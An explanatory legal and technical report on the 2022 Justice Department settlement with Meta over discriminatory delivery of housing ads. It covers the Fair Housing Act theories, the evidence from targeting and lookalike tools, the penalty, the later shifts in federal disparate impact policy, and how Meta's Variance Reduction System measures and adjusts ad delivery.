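# United States v. Meta Platforms: the 2022 settlement over discriminatory delivery of housing ads

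## What did the government say was wrong with Meta's housing ads?

On June 21, 2022, the US Justice Department sued Meta Platforms, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, in the federal district court for the Southern District of New York. It alleged that Meta had for years discriminated against users in deciding who saw housing ads, violating the Fair Housing Act (FHA), which bans discrimination in housing. The two sides filed a settlement the same day, and the court approved it on June 27. The department called the suit its first challenge to algorithmic bias under the FHA. Meta denied the allegations but agreed to pay a civil penalty, retire one of its targeting tools for housing ads, and build a system to even out who sees them.

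In 2022, the government argued that Meta's own software selected who saw housing ads partly by race and sex, even when a landlord asked to reach everyone. Earlier complaints about housing ads on Facebook had mostly concerned landlords who used the site's menus to exclude people.

### The law and the ad auction

The Fair Housing Act of 1968 forbids discrimination in housing sales, rentals and advertising based on seven protected characteristics: race, color, religion, sex, disability, familial status (chiefly, living with children under 18) and national origin. The Justice Department's *Complaint* (2022) cites the Act's ban on housing ads that indicate a preference or limitation based on a protected characteristic, and its bans on making homes unavailable, or falsely presenting them as unavailable, for the same reason. It also cites a rule from the Department of Housing and Urban Development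 (HUD), which administers the Act, that bars advertisers from choosing media or locations that "deny particular segments of the housing market information about housing opportunities" because of a protected characteristic. The government argued that software does the same thing when it shows a listing to some users and withholds it from others.

The Justice Department pleaded both theories of discrimination available under the Fair Housing Act, disparate treatment and disparate impact, against each of the three parts of Meta's ad system that it challenged. Disparate treatment means intentionally treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact covers a practice that disproportionately harms a protected group without adequate justification, even if no one intended to discriminate. The Supreme Court accepted disparate impact claims under the Act in 2015. A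 defendant can answer such a claim by showing that the practice serves a substantial, legitimate interest, but the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory practice would also serve that interest.

Those three parts can be sorted using a distinction that *Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) makes between the advertiser's decisions and the platform's. In targeting, the advertiser uses Meta's tools to choose who may receive an ad. The users who fit that choice are the eligible audience (the settlement later limited the term to people to whom Meta had shown some ad in the previous 30 days). In delivery, Meta automatically chooses which eligible users see the ad, and those users are the actual audience. Many eligible users may never see the ad because Meta stops delivering it when the advertiser's budget runs out.

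Delivery works by auction. Whenever a space for an ad opens in a user's feed, Meta's system compares the ads for which that user is eligible and shows the one with the highest total value:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality

The bid is what the advertiser will pay for a result such as a click. The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely a particular user is to produce that result. Ad quality is another score, which according to the Justice Department is also partly personalized.

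Suppose a landlord bids $2 per click and ad quality doesn't affect the auction. Meta's models predict a 3% chance that one user will click and a 1% chance that a neighbor will, so the ad is worth 6 cents in the first user's auction and 2 cents in the neighbor's. A rival ad worth 4 cents in both auctions would lose the first and win the second, so the neighbor wouldn't see the landlord's ad, even though the landlord targeted both users. If the models systematically predict lower click rates for one racial group, that group sees fewer of the landlord's ads.

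The price of reaching different groups can also skew who sees an ad. Ali and colleagues ran identical ads, targeted at the same audience, with different daily budgets. Men made up over 55% of the people reached with the smallest budgets and under 45% with large ones. This is consistent with women costing more to reach, so that advertisers with small budgets lose the auctions to show them ads.

### From HUD's complaint to the lawsuit

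The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), a civil rights organization, and several other groups sued Meta in March 2018 over its ad targeting options. On August 13, 2018, HUD's Assistant Secretary for Fair Housing and Equal Opportunity filed a separate administrative complaint. Meta settled the private suit in March 2019. It agreed to stop advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit ads by age, gender or ZIP code, and to rework a tool that found users similar to an advertiser's customers. The settlement did not require Meta to change how it delivered ads.

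HUD issued a formal charge of discrimination on March 28, 2019, that also covered ad delivery. HUD (2019) argued that when the company grouped users by similar behavior and presumed they shared an interest in an ad, the effect was the same as if an advertiser had deliberately excluded people. HUD Secretary Ben Carson compared using a computer to limit housing choices with "slamming a door in someone's face."

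Company spokesman Joe Osborne said, "We're surprised," and added that Facebook had been working with HUD on its concerns, Praise Philly's *Solomon Jones' Big Three* reported. According to Ali and colleagues, the company also claimed that HUD had "no evidence" that its delivery systems created discrimination. Ali and colleagues released the first version of their own study, which presented such evidence, six days after the charge.

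A HUD charge goes before an administrative law judge unless one of the parties chooses federal court, as Meta did on April 16, 2019. The Justice Department then had 30 days to sue, but the two sides agreed to extensions, the last of which ran to June 21, 2022, and the government sued that day. In the Justice Department's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Joint Motion for Approval* (2022), the two sides told the court they had negotiated for more than three years.

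### Targeting by trait

The first allegation concerned the targeting options Meta offered housing advertisers. Until 2019, advertisers could use Ads Manager, Meta's tool for setting up campaigns, to include or exclude people by categories that Meta had compiled from users' profiles and behavior. They could exclude all men or all women with one button. Other categories covered "Moms of grade school kids" and people with an interest in "Orthodox Judaism" or "Wheelchair ramp." *Facebook Settles Lawsuit Stemming from HUD Discrimination Complaint* (Hendrix, 2022) quotes more categories from HUD's 2019 charge, including "foreigners" and "Hijab Fashion."

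The most contested category was "ethnic affinity," which Meta renamed "multicultural affinity" before November 2017. Meta said the category recorded users' interest in an ethnic group, not their membership in it. The Justice Department countered by citing the company's own marketing. At a panel in March 2016, a Facebook executive had said that the company's system "knows who is in the African American demographic."

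Meta also approved housing ads with ethnic exclusions after saying it would prevent them. In October 2016, it approved housing ads whose buyers had excluded users with African American, Asian American or Spanish-dominant Hispanic affinities. The next month it said it would disable such exclusions for housing ads, and in February 2017 it promised automated screening for illegal ads. In November 2017, it approved rental ads with the same kinds of exclusion. HUD's investigators built test ads that excluded women, mothers, and users with an African American affinity or an interest in Islam, and the system gave no warning.

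The government alleged disparate treatment, arguing that Meta had created these categories on purpose and was deliberately indifferent to how landlords used them. It also alleged disparate impact, arguing that the categories reduced protected groups' chances of seeing housing ads and that Meta could earn its revenue and show people relevant ads by less discriminatory means.

The evidence about the options advertisers could use is the most direct in the case, since anyone with an advertising account could have reproduced it at the time. It is also the oldest, and the 2019 settlement had removed many of those options. The government claimed that the changes were not enough, and gave one dated example from after that settlement. It said that in April 2021 advertisers could still use supposedly prohibited options for credit ads, but the example did not involve housing ads.

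### Lookalike and Special Ad Audience

The second allegation concerned a tool that uses Meta's algorithm to find users similar to a source audience the advertiser supplies, such as a customer list or visitors to its website. The original version, Lookalike Audience, used sex, age and religion, among many other factors. In 2019, Meta replaced it for housing, job and credit ads with Special Ad Audience, which, under the NFHA settlement, did not use age, gender, relationship status, religious views, school, political views or ZIP code.

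An algorithm that looks for users similar to a list of men can find men even without a field for gender, because the pages people follow and the friends they have correlate with their sex. The Justice Department alleged that Facebook employees had acknowledged this in 2018, the year before the company agreed to leave that field out.

The government's main evidence was a test in which an all-male source audience produced an audience that was 99% male with the old tool and more than 95% male with the new one. *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"* (Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) reported the test. The researchers uploaded the details of 10,000 male voters from New York records, had each tool build an audience equal to 1% of US users, and ran the same ad to both audiences. The ad was a plain notice for Google's web search, not housing. They could use the new tool for it because Facebook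 did not check whether ads that buyers labeled as housing, employment or credit ads really were.

The researchers measured who saw the ad, so their results combine the tool's effect with any skew that delivery added. Delivery may therefore explain some of the skew toward men. With the old tool, even a source list split evenly between men and women produced an audience of about 70% men. But from a list of only women, the new tool produced an audience of 91.2% women, which is harder to attribute to delivery because the general skew was toward men.

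The evidence on race is weaker. Facebook gives advertisers no racial breakdown, so Sapiezynski and colleagues measured the overlap between the new audiences and large lists of North Carolina voters whose race they knew. An audience that Special Ad Audience built from 10,000 Black voters included about 62% of the people on the list of Black voters and 12% of those on the list of white voters. The researchers called this result only suggestive because they did not know the race of most people in the audiences. The government accordingly limited its disparate impact claim against the tool to "at least" sex.

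The government's claim of intent is easier to make for the old tool, because Meta had fed users' sex into it directly. For the new one, the government had to argue that Meta knowingly kept relying on data in which sex was encoded. Sapiezynski and colleagues faulted the promise Facebook had made to the NFHA, and did not think Facebook had broken it or built the tool wrongly. In August 2019, five months after charging Facebook, HUD proposed a rule that took an approach similar to that promise. It would have let companies defeat a disparate impact claim by showing that their model's inputs were not close substitutes for protected characteristics. The researchers offered their results as an argument against that rule as well.

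### The delivery algorithms

The third allegation concerned the part of the system that the NFHA settlement had not changed. Meta uses machine-learning models, which the Justice Department called "Personalization Algorithms," to calculate the estimated action rate in each auction. The government said Meta gave these models access to all the data it had gathered about its users. That included the sex they gave when they signed up, religion and family details from their profiles, membership of groups with names like "Single Black Mothers," the skin tone and hair of the cartoon avatars they made of themselves, and the same information about their friends. If a protected characteristic helps predict clicks, the models can use it, directly or through a proxy.

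The government based its claim of intent on Meta's design choices, alleging that Meta supplied the data, built no technical barrier to decisions based on protected characteristics and did not correct the output. The Justice Department also alleged that Meta recognized in 2018 that its use of these models involved disparate treatment, but quoted no internal document showing this. The disparate impact claim here was "at least based on race."

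The government also objected to Meta's use of old data. Before 2019, some landlords had excluded groups such as parents from their ads. Those parents could not click on ads they never received, so only users who did receive them could show interest. The government argued that models trained on those records would underestimate parents' interest in housing ads. Because of the low predictions, housing ads would lose auctions to reach parents, who would go on missing them even after the options to exclude parents were gone. The government called the data "tainted" and faulted Meta for neither removing nor repairing it.

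The mechanism is plausible, but the Justice Department said only that it was likely and reported no measurement. Whether it occurred depends largely on how Meta trained its models. A model that learns only from ads people saw would have little information about the excluded users, but it would not have evidence that they lacked interest.

The government cited tests as evidence that ad delivery itself was skewed. It first cited researchers who had found that housing ads picturing a Black family were less likely to reach white users than otherwise identical ads picturing a white family, with no targeting by race. The Justice Department did not name the study. The closest match is the work of Ali and colleagues, but its finding is slightly different. An earlier version of their paper describes housing ads that showed a house alone, a Black family or a white family, with audiences that ranged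 from over 85% white to over 65% Black. The researchers could not tell which features of the ads caused this variation.

The ads in the paper's final version no longer show families. They differ in whether the home is for rent or for sale and whether it looks like a luxury property or a fixer-upper. To estimate race, the researchers uploaded lists of white voters from some North Carolina media markets and Black voters from others, then inferred race from the locations Facebook reported. They ran each ad again with the regions swapped so that regional differences in taste would not be mistaken for racial ones. With the same targeting and budget, the ads reached audiences that ranged from just over 51% Black to over 72% Black. This is good evidence that an ad's content can change the racial makeup of its audience, but it does not isolate the effect of the family pictured, and the researchers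 warned against generalizing from their few ads to all housing ads.

In another experiment, they made photographs 98% transparent, so that a person saw a white square but the image data remained in the file. When they targeted all US users, ads with invisible pictures of stereotypically male subjects went to audiences that were about 60% men, compared with about 45% for stereotypically female subjects. Users could not have reacted to pictures they could not see, so Facebook's software had evidently classified the images and delivered the ads accordingly.

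For the government's own test, investigators randomly picked real ads for single-family homes in two adjacent towns in the Southern District of New York. One town was more than 60% African American and the other more than 90% White, and their house prices also differed. The investigators placed more than 150 ads, targeting equal numbers of Black and White users who lived near the towns but not in them and were similar in income, age and sex. Meta's system delivered the ads more than 80,000 times. It disproportionately showed ads for homes in the mostly White town to White users and ads for homes in the mostly Black town to Black users.

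This test suits the legal question better than either academic study because the ads offered actual homes and the matching on income addresses the obvious objection about price. The Justice Department said that further tests ruled out users' expressed interest in one of the towns as the cause, and that tests in neighborhoods outside the Southern District also found racial disparities. It argued from these results that delivery reinforced segregated housing.

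In its complaint, the Justice Department called the steering "substantial and highly statistically significant" but gave no percentages, so readers outside the case can't tell from it how large the disparity was. Statistical significance is little help in judging its size, because even a small gap can be significant in a large sample. If 80,000 deliveries were split evenly between two sets of ads, and each delivery were independent, a gap of one percentage point would pass the usual test of significance.

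### Meta's answer

In the joint memorandum to the court, Meta denied all wrongdoing and disputed that the Fair Housing Act applied to the alleged conduct, but did not argue the point there. In an earlier private case, it had claimed immunity under Section 230, the federal law that shields internet platforms from liability for what others publish on them, arguing that advertisers were "wholly responsible for deciding where, how, and when to publish their ads." That defense fits the first allegation better than the third, since advertisers do not control delivery. Ali and colleagues called the claim misleading for this reason, but noted that courts had not yet directly considered how delivery affects a platform's immunity.

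Meta's public response, *Expanding Our Work on Ads Fairness* (Austin, 2022), presented the settlement as the product of "more than a year of collaboration with HUD." Austin, the company's vice president of civil rights, described Special Ad Audience as an early attempt to address concerns in a field that had since advanced. He said Meta would extend its new delivery method to job and credit ads, though the suit did not require it. He did not discuss the government's tests.

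No court tested the allegations. The Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) took effect before any witness had testified, without an admission by Meta or a finding of liability. The judge only had to decide whether the deal was fair, reasonable and in the public interest, so no one was cross-examined about the two-town test.

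## What did the settlement require, and what legal force did it have?

Judge John G. Koeltl approved the agreement on June 27, 2022, making it a final judgment and an injunction, so Meta's promises became court orders. The orders applied to housing ads on Facebook, Instagram and Messenger, including ads for mortgages, homeowner's insurance and appraisals. Many of the orders only required Meta to continue something it already did.

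### Old duties and new ones

Meta agreed with the Justice Department to keep the changes it had made to housing ads under its 2019 settlement with the NFHA. The new duties mostly concerned ad delivery, lookalike tools and outside checks.

| Area | Already in place | Added in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Public library of housing ads | Anyone can search active ads by advertiser or targeted location | Tell users that the library exists |
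| Identifying housing ads | Screen ads before publication | Report error counts every four months |
| Targeting options | Offer none that describe or relate to protected characteristics | Give the government 30 days to review new options |
| Lookalike tools | Special Ad Audience in place of Lookalike Audience | Neither tool for housing ads by December 31, 2022 |
| Delivery | No duty | Build the Variance Reduction System (VRS) and let an independent reviewer, paid by Meta, check its results |
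| Advertisers | Make them certify compliance with discrimination law and give them educational material | No new duty |
| Meta's staff | No duty | Train seven groups, including machine-learning and ad-ranking engineers, within a year |

The settlement restricted ad targeting options based on their names. Meta could not offer an option whose name directly described people with a protected characteristic or appeared to be associated with them. An option with a neutral name could be allowed even if nearly everyone it selected was of one race. Meta judged its existing options itself, but it needed the court's approval to add a new one if the government objected and the two sides could not agree.

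The settlement required Meta to stop offering Special Ad Audience for housing ads and to stop delivering ads that advertisers had already targeted with it. Meta also could not bring back Lookalike Audience as a replacement. In 2019 Meta had tried to fix Lookalike Audience by removing inputs such as gender, but Sapiezynski and colleagues found that the resulting audiences were almost as skewed by sex as before. Meta also chose to retire Special Ad Audience for job and credit ads, according to Axios' *Meta to rework housing ad system under DOJ discrimination settlement*.

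The settlement required Meta to build the VRS so that the people who saw an ad would more closely match the people eligible to see it in sex and estimated race or ethnicity. The government had alleged discrimination on all seven protected characteristics, but the agreement set no delivery targets for religion, disability or familial status. Axios reported that Meta's Roy Austin also named age when he announced the system, but age is not a protected characteristic under the Fair Housing Act, and the agreement did not require Meta to measure it.

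For ad delivery, the 2022 agreement regulated only the system's outputs, whereas the 2019 settlement had restricted the inputs to a tool. Meta did not have to stop feeding data about protected characteristics into its delivery models or repair the old records that the government had called "tainted."

### Six months to agree on targets

The agreement did not specify how far the VRS had to narrow the gap between the two audiences. Meta and the government had until December 16, 2022, to agree on a target, and were to meet monthly about the system's development. If they failed to agree, the settlement would become void after December 31, both sides would return to their earlier legal positions, and the government could take its lawsuit to trial. If they succeeded, the settlement would run for four years from the court's approval.

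The ban on Special Ad Audience had the same December 31 deadline, so a failed negotiation would have freed Meta from the ban just as it was due to take full effect.

Meta and the United States both had to agree to the targets for the new Variance Reduction System (VRS), and Meta could have let the deal lapse as long as it had negotiated in good faith. Officials described the arrangement as more one-sided than this. In *United States Attorney Resolves Groundbreaking Suit Against Meta Platforms, Inc*, the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, said, correctly, that the agreement would end if the United States found the new system insufficient. The government's leverage was that it could take Meta to trial, and it did not give up its past claims until the VRS was due to go live.

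On December 29, the two sides told the judge that they had agreed in principle. The next day he moved three dates to January 9, 2023: the end of the initial term, the deadline for notifying him and the deadline for putting the VRS into operation. The two sides met the new deadline. The Justice Department's letter in *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc. f/k/a Facebook, Inc* (2023) set out the targets and confirmed that the term would end on June 27, 2026. The four-year term had started with the court's approval, so the targets applied for just under three and a half years.

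### What would have happened if Meta fell short

Every four months, Meta had to report whether it had met the targets, and the reviewer had to verify the report or explain why it couldn't. The reviewer needed expertise in algorithmic fairness and could not have worked for either side on this case. Meta proposed a candidate, the government could object, and the judge would choose if the two sides could not agree. The consulting firm Guidehouse became the reviewer.

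Meta had to give the reviewer whatever information it needed to verify compliance, and the judge would resolve any dispute over what that included. But Meta could mark information as confidential, and the reviewer could then share it only with the government, so the public would see the reviewer's conclusion but might not see the data behind it.

If Meta missed the targets once, it only had to explain the likely cause and describe how it would fix the problem in the next period. The agreement did not expressly provide for dispute resolution until Meta had missed the targets in two consecutive periods, a total of eight months. The government then had to give written notice and allow at least 60 days for talks before going to the judge. Meta could therefore have missed the targets in every other period without meeting this condition, although the government might have argued that a single failure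 was a violation under the agreement's general enforcement clause.

For a violation, the judge could impose "any remedy authorized by law or equity." The settlement had no schedule of fines, so the penalty would have depended on what the government asked for and what the judge thought fair. Since Meta's duties were part of an injunction, the possible remedies included holding the company in contempt of court. This gave the agreement more force than a voluntary commitment or a private contract, but the government had to be willing to enforce it.

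### A penalty of 32 seconds' revenue

Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054. That was about one dollar for every million dollars of its 2021 advertising revenue, which the Justice Department had put at $114.9 billion in its complaint.

The government could not have obtained a larger civil penalty. The Fair Housing Act caps the penalty for a first violation at $50,000, which inflation adjustments had raised to $115,054 by 2022. The cap for later violations is about twice as high. Neither cap depends on the defendant's revenue or the number of people affected.

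The cap would not have limited damages, which grow with the harm and the number of people harmed. The complaint asked for damages on behalf of the people Meta had allegedly injured, but the agreement provided none, and the government gave up its claim to them when it released Meta from liability. Proving damages would have been hard, since few people can know about a housing ad they never saw. The release covered only the government's claims, so it did not stop users from suing.

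A penalty this small could hardly deter a company of Meta's size. Any deterrence had to come from the cost of building and running the VRS, the loss of a targeting tool and the prospect of returning to court.

### How new was it?

The suit was the Justice Department's first to challenge algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act, but others had already taken legal action over Meta's housing ads. HUD had charged the company over the same delivery system in 2019, and the NFHA had sued over ad targeting in 2018. In August 2018, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, part of the department, filed a statement supporting the plaintiffs in the NFHA's case. It argued that federal law did not shield Facebook from liability for delivering housing ads.

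The department also said the settlement was the first time that Meta would be "subject to court oversight for its ad targeting and delivery system." This claim is harder to assess because the same court, the Southern District of New York, had entered the NFHA settlement, with its limits on targeting, on March 29, 2019. The docket numbers of both cases carry the same judge's initials.

The claim is clearly true of delivery, which the 2019 settlement did not cover. For targeting, it depends on how much power the judge kept to enforce the earlier settlement, and the department did not address that in its announcement. The 2022 agreement at least gave the court a more active role, because Meta could not add a disputed targeting option without the court's permission.

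### What the judgment settled

In approving the settlement, Judge Koeltl found that the parties had negotiated in good faith, but he made no finding on whether Meta had discriminated.

The judgment bound both sides. The government permanently gave up its Fair Housing Act claims over the conduct alleged in the complaint up to June 27, 2022. It also promised not to file new suits over related conduct while the agreement lasted. Meta had to obey the injunction, and anyone who bought part of its business to run it in a similar way would have had to take on Meta's remaining duties under it.

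The judgment is much less useful to other plaintiffs. Courts can stop a party from reopening a question it has already litigated and lost, but Meta settled without litigating the questions in this case. The Supreme Court explained in *Arizona v. California* in 2000 that a consent judgment ordinarily ends the claim between the parties without deciding the underlying issues. A renter who sued Meta today would still have to prove that its delivery system discriminated. Meta could again argue that the Act doesn't apply to ad delivery, or that Section 230 protects the company.

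The VRS built under the settlement may be more useful to such a plaintiff than the judgment. If it works, it would be evidence that a less discriminatory practice exists, because it would show that a large platform can adjust ad delivery by group and still sell ads. A court would have to decide how well the system worked and whether another company could do the same.

### The end of the term

The agreement was due to expire on June 27, 2026, and probably did so without a formal proceeding, since it required no closing hearing or final certificate. The court could enforce it only during its term. As of early December 2026, neither side appears to have announced an early termination, an extension or a final assessment. (Most news that year about a "Meta settlement" concerned an unrelated child-safety case.) Ending the agreement early would have required the court's approval even if both sides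 wanted it, so there should be a public filing if that happened.

The government has published little that would resolve this question. The Justice Department last updated its web page on the case on January 21, 2025, about 17 months before the settlement's term ended.

The evidence on Meta's targeting limits is better, though it also predates the end date. Meta's developer guide *Special Ad Categories*, updated on May 21, 2026, still listed lookalike audiences as unavailable for housing ads. Advertisers could not choose a gender or a ZIP code, had to include ages 18 through 65 and over, and in the United States had to cover at least a 15-mile radius around any chosen place. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to company policies, recorded similar limits on Meta's help page that day.

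Meta has some reason to keep these rules. It also applies them to job and financial ads, and to housing ads in Canada and parts of Europe, where the agreement with the Justice Department had no force. Dropping them for American housing ads would mean making an exception, and the change would be easy to notice because any advertiser could see the options return.

Meta's developer guide does not mention the VRS, and no public statement shows whether the company kept it running after June 27. An advertiser can't see whether the system is adjusting an ad's delivery. If Meta had switched it off, outsiders would probably need to run experiments to find out, because the agreement no longer required the company to report to anyone.

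The government's promise not to sue expired with the agreement. The government could now bring a new case over Meta's conduct since June 27, 2022, subject to the usual time limits. But federal policy on disparate impact has changed sharply since the last case was filed.

### Washington turns against disparate impact

On April 23, 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible." The order instructed agencies to review their regulations and to reconsider existing consent judgments that relied on the theory. The Meta judgment was an obvious candidate for reconsideration, since the government had pleaded disparate impact against every part of the ad system it challenged and the VRS targets measured outcomes by sex and race. The government had also pleaded intentional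 discrimination, which the order did not reject. For the last 14 months of the judgment's term, an administration opposed to one of the case's two legal theories was responsible for enforcing it.

HUD moved to remove its own disparate impact rule in August 2025, when it sent a draft to the White House budget office, according to a court filing quoted in Consumer Finance Monitor's *HUD proposes to remove its Fair Housing Act disparate impact rule* (2026). HUD had labeled the draft a final rule, but on January 14, 2026, it published a proposal instead, with 30 days for public comment rather than its usual minimum of 60.

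HUD (2026) proposed to delete its disparate impact regulations, which set out who has to prove what in such cases, and leave the subject to the courts. HUD had adopted the regulations in 2013 and issued a narrower version in 2020. A federal court in Massachusetts blocked the narrower version before it took effect, and HUD restored the original approach in 2023. In its 2026 proposal, HUD argued that the regulations were unnecessary because case law kept developing and because the Supreme Court had ruled in 2024 that judges need not defer to an agency's reading of a statute.

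HUD maintained that deleting the rules would not "affect any rights or obligations." That is right in the narrow sense that HUD cannot repeal the Fair Housing Act or overturn the 2015 Supreme Court decision that allows disparate impact claims under it. Lehman (2026) explained in *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* that courts would decide when such claims are viable, without guidance from agency regulations.

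In its comment on the proposal, the NFHA (2026) objected that HUD was doing more than deferring to judges, noting that HUD had already announced it would not enforce the Act on disparate impact claims. This is the stronger argument about practical effects, because a right that only private plaintiffs enforce is less useful to people who can't tell that an algorithm has excluded them. A HUD official filed the complaint that began the Meta case, and few private groups could have afforded the investigation that followed.

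HUD does not appear to have issued a final rule as of early December 2026. Two other agencies have already cut back their disparate impact regulations, though neither change altered the law on housing ads. On December 9, 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI, the law against discrimination in federally funded programs, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). The Education Department rescinded its own disparate impact rule in July 2026, ABC News reported in *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).

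The federal government's remaining enforcement has also become harder to track. HUD and the Justice Department refused to share their housing complaint data for NFHA's *2026 Fair Housing Trends Report* (2026), the first refusal since the series began in 1996. NFHA could reconstruct the Justice Department's figures from that department's public case website, but it could not reconstruct HUD's.

States can still act, and 14 state attorneys general said in guidance issued on September 17, 2026, that they would keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections, including those in housing (NFHA, 2026). A new disparate-impact challenge to Meta's ad delivery is now more likely to come from one of them or a private group than from the department that brought the first challenge.

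## How does the Variance Reduction System work, and did Meta meet its targets?

Meta met every target for the Variance Reduction System (VRS) from January 2023 through August 2024, according to the outside reviewer, Guidehouse. No later results appear to be public. The targets are all based on variance, which is how much the mix of people who saw an ad differed from the mix who could have seen it.

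### Measuring the gap

Meta calculates variance separately for sex, which it takes from users' profiles, and for race or ethnicity, which it estimates. It starts with the eligible ratio, which is each group's share of the eligible audience, with each user weighted by the number of ads Meta showed them in the previous 30 days. Meta uses this weighting because it has few chances to show any ad to someone who rarely opens Facebook. If the eligible audience were one woman who had seen 300 ads and one man who had seen 100, the eligible ratio would be 75% women.

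The delivery ratio is each group's share of the ad's impressions. Variance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two ratios:

variance = ½ × Σ |delivery ratio − eligible ratio|

Suppose the eligible ratio is 50% women and 50% men, but 40% of impressions go to women and 60% to men. The two differences are 10 points each, so they add up to 20, and half of that gives a variance of 10%. Without the halving, the formula would count each misplaced impression twice, once for the group that lost it and once for the group that gained it. Moving 10 of every 100 impressions from men to women would match the eligible ratio.

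For race and ethnicity Meta uses four groups. These numbers are invented:

| | Black | Hispanic | White | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible ratio | 15% | 20% | 55% | 10% |
| Delivery ratio | 9% | 18% | 65% | 8% |
| Difference (points) | 6 | 2 | 10 | 2 |

The differences again add up to 20, so the variance is again 10%. But Black users received 40% fewer impressions than would be proportional to their share of the eligible audience. If Black users made up only 5% of the eligible audience, an ad could reach none of them and still have a variance of just 5%.

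Meta measures sex and race separately, so an ad could also match the eligible audience on both and still miss Black women. The formula counts impressions, so showing one woman an ad ten times has the same effect as showing it once to ten women.

Meta's technical paper on the system, *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023), notes that the baseline Meta agreed with the government does not account for differences in groups' interest in an ad. The baseline also reflects the advertiser's targeting, so if a landlord targets a mostly white area, the VRS will aim for a mostly white audience.

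Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023), the first of five reports with that title, describes the 30-day weights differently, as counting only the housing ads each user saw. If that is right, groups that Meta had shown few housing ads would count for less in the baseline, and the VRS would aim to reproduce part of the old skew.

### Changing who wins the auction

When a housing ad starts running, the VRS does not adjust the first batch of impressions. It then counts the viewers by group, compares the result with an estimate of the eligible ratio, and adjusts the ad's chances in the next batch. This repeats until the campaign ends. In an example Meta gives, a batch is 15 impressions, so an ad with 15,000 impressions goes through 1,000 batches. An ad with 150 goes through only ten, so the VRS has few opportunities to correct the delivery of small ads.

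The VRS responds to a gap whatever its cause. Meta's click predictions, the price of reaching a group, and chance can all produce a gap, and the company found these causes hard to tell apart.

The adjustment is a multiplier on the part of an ad's auction score that comes from the advertiser's bid. In a research paper by Meta employees, Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, give the formula in essentially this form:

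total value = bid value × multiplier + ad quality

Bid value is what the impression is worth to the advertiser. In the earlier example of a landlord's ad, it was 6 cents for one user and 2 cents for the neighbor. Suppose that ad quality adds 1 cent and that a rival ad has a total value of 4 cents in both auctions. All the numbers here are invented:

| Viewer | Multiplier | Landlord's total | Rival's total | Winner |
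|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbor | 1 (no change) | 2 + 1 = 3 cents | 4 cents | Rival |
| Neighbor | 2 | 4 + 1 = 5 cents | 4 cents | Landlord |
| First user | 1 (no change) | 6 + 1 = 7 cents | 4 cents | Landlord |
| First user | 0.4 | 2.4 + 1 = 3.4 cents | 4 cents | Rival |

Any multiplier above 1.5 would have won the neighbor's auction, but Meta doesn't calculate the multiplier needed for each auction. It applies one fixed increase, large enough to have ranked a housing ad first in roughly 40% of past auctions. Timmaraju and colleagues also tried a version that lowers the ad's bid whenever it doesn't raise it, using a fixed cut that would have ranked the ad last about 85% of the time.

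The researchers tested both versions for two weeks on Meta's live ad system. The version that only raised bids reduced the share of ads with a variance above 10% by about 54% for sex and 30% for race. The version that both raised and lowered bids reduced it by about 76% for sex and 54% for race. Both versions had done better in simulation, which the researchers attributed to the demands of running the system live and to flaws in the simulator. They did not report what share of ads had exceeded 10% to begin with, or which version Meta went on to use.

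### Steering by group without labels

In each auction, the VRS receives a numerical summary of the viewer's past activity and the direction of the ad's current gap, for instance that women are underserved. It does not receive the viewer's sex or race, and Meta excludes from the summary any data that directly record either one.

The system uses group totals to learn whose auctions to adjust. Suppose women are underserved, and a training batch of 15 impressions goes to nine women and six men. The reward for the batch is 9 − 6 = 3. A neural network scores each of the 15 viewers and is trained to make the scores add up to 3. One batch can't reveal which viewers were women, but over many batches the network's errors shrink if it gives scores near +1 to people whose activity resembles women's and near −1 to people whose activity resembles men's. In a live auction, a positive score counts toward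 raising the bid.

Meta trains one network for sex and another for race. Timmaraju and colleagues gave the two equal weight and chose not to raise the bid when their outputs conflict. If an ad underserves both women and Black users, the VRS therefore raises the bid only for viewers whom both networks score positively.

A network trained this way in effect estimates the viewer's sex or race, even though Meta never records the estimate as such. Meta concedes that the activity summaries are "likely to have some correlation" with demographics, and the system could not steer ad delivery without that correlation. The same correlation had skewed Special Ad Audience, but the VRS uses it to counteract a skew.

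The design helps protect privacy because Meta keeps no list of users' races that an employee could look up or a hacker could steal. But the system still takes race and sex into account, using demographic counts to define its goal, train its networks and set the direction of each adjustment. When an ad's budget is fixed, an extra impression for one group generally means one fewer for another, so some people will miss a housing ad because of the group they appear to belong to.

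A user in that position might call this disparate treatment. Meta could answer that the VRS only offsets a skew that its own delivery system would otherwise introduce. Judge Koeltl did not rule on the question because he approved the settlement six months before Meta launched the system.

Separately, Meta said it was removing data fields from its delivery models for housing ads in the United States and Canada if the fields record protected characteristics or have names suggesting that they might. The settlement did not require this. The change would address part of the government's complaint about the models' inputs, but it would not remove proxies with neutral names.

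### Estimates, noise and samples

Meta does not ask users their race, so it relies on Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines census data on surnames and places:

P(group | surname, ZIP code) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(ZIP code | group)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 60% of people with a certain surname are white and 40% are Black, and that a Black American is three times as likely as a white American to live in a certain ZIP code. The two products are 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 and 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, so BISG estimates a two-in-three chance that someone with that name and address is Black. Meta assigns a person to a group if the probability exceeds 50%. Otherwise it treats the person's race as unknown and leaves that person's impressions out of the calculation for race.

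The method tends to misclassify people who live where their group is rare, such as a Black family with a common surname in a mostly white suburb. This is a serious weakness in a case about residential segregation. Meta's totals can still be roughly right if errors in opposite directions cancel out, but nobody can check this without users' self-reported race.

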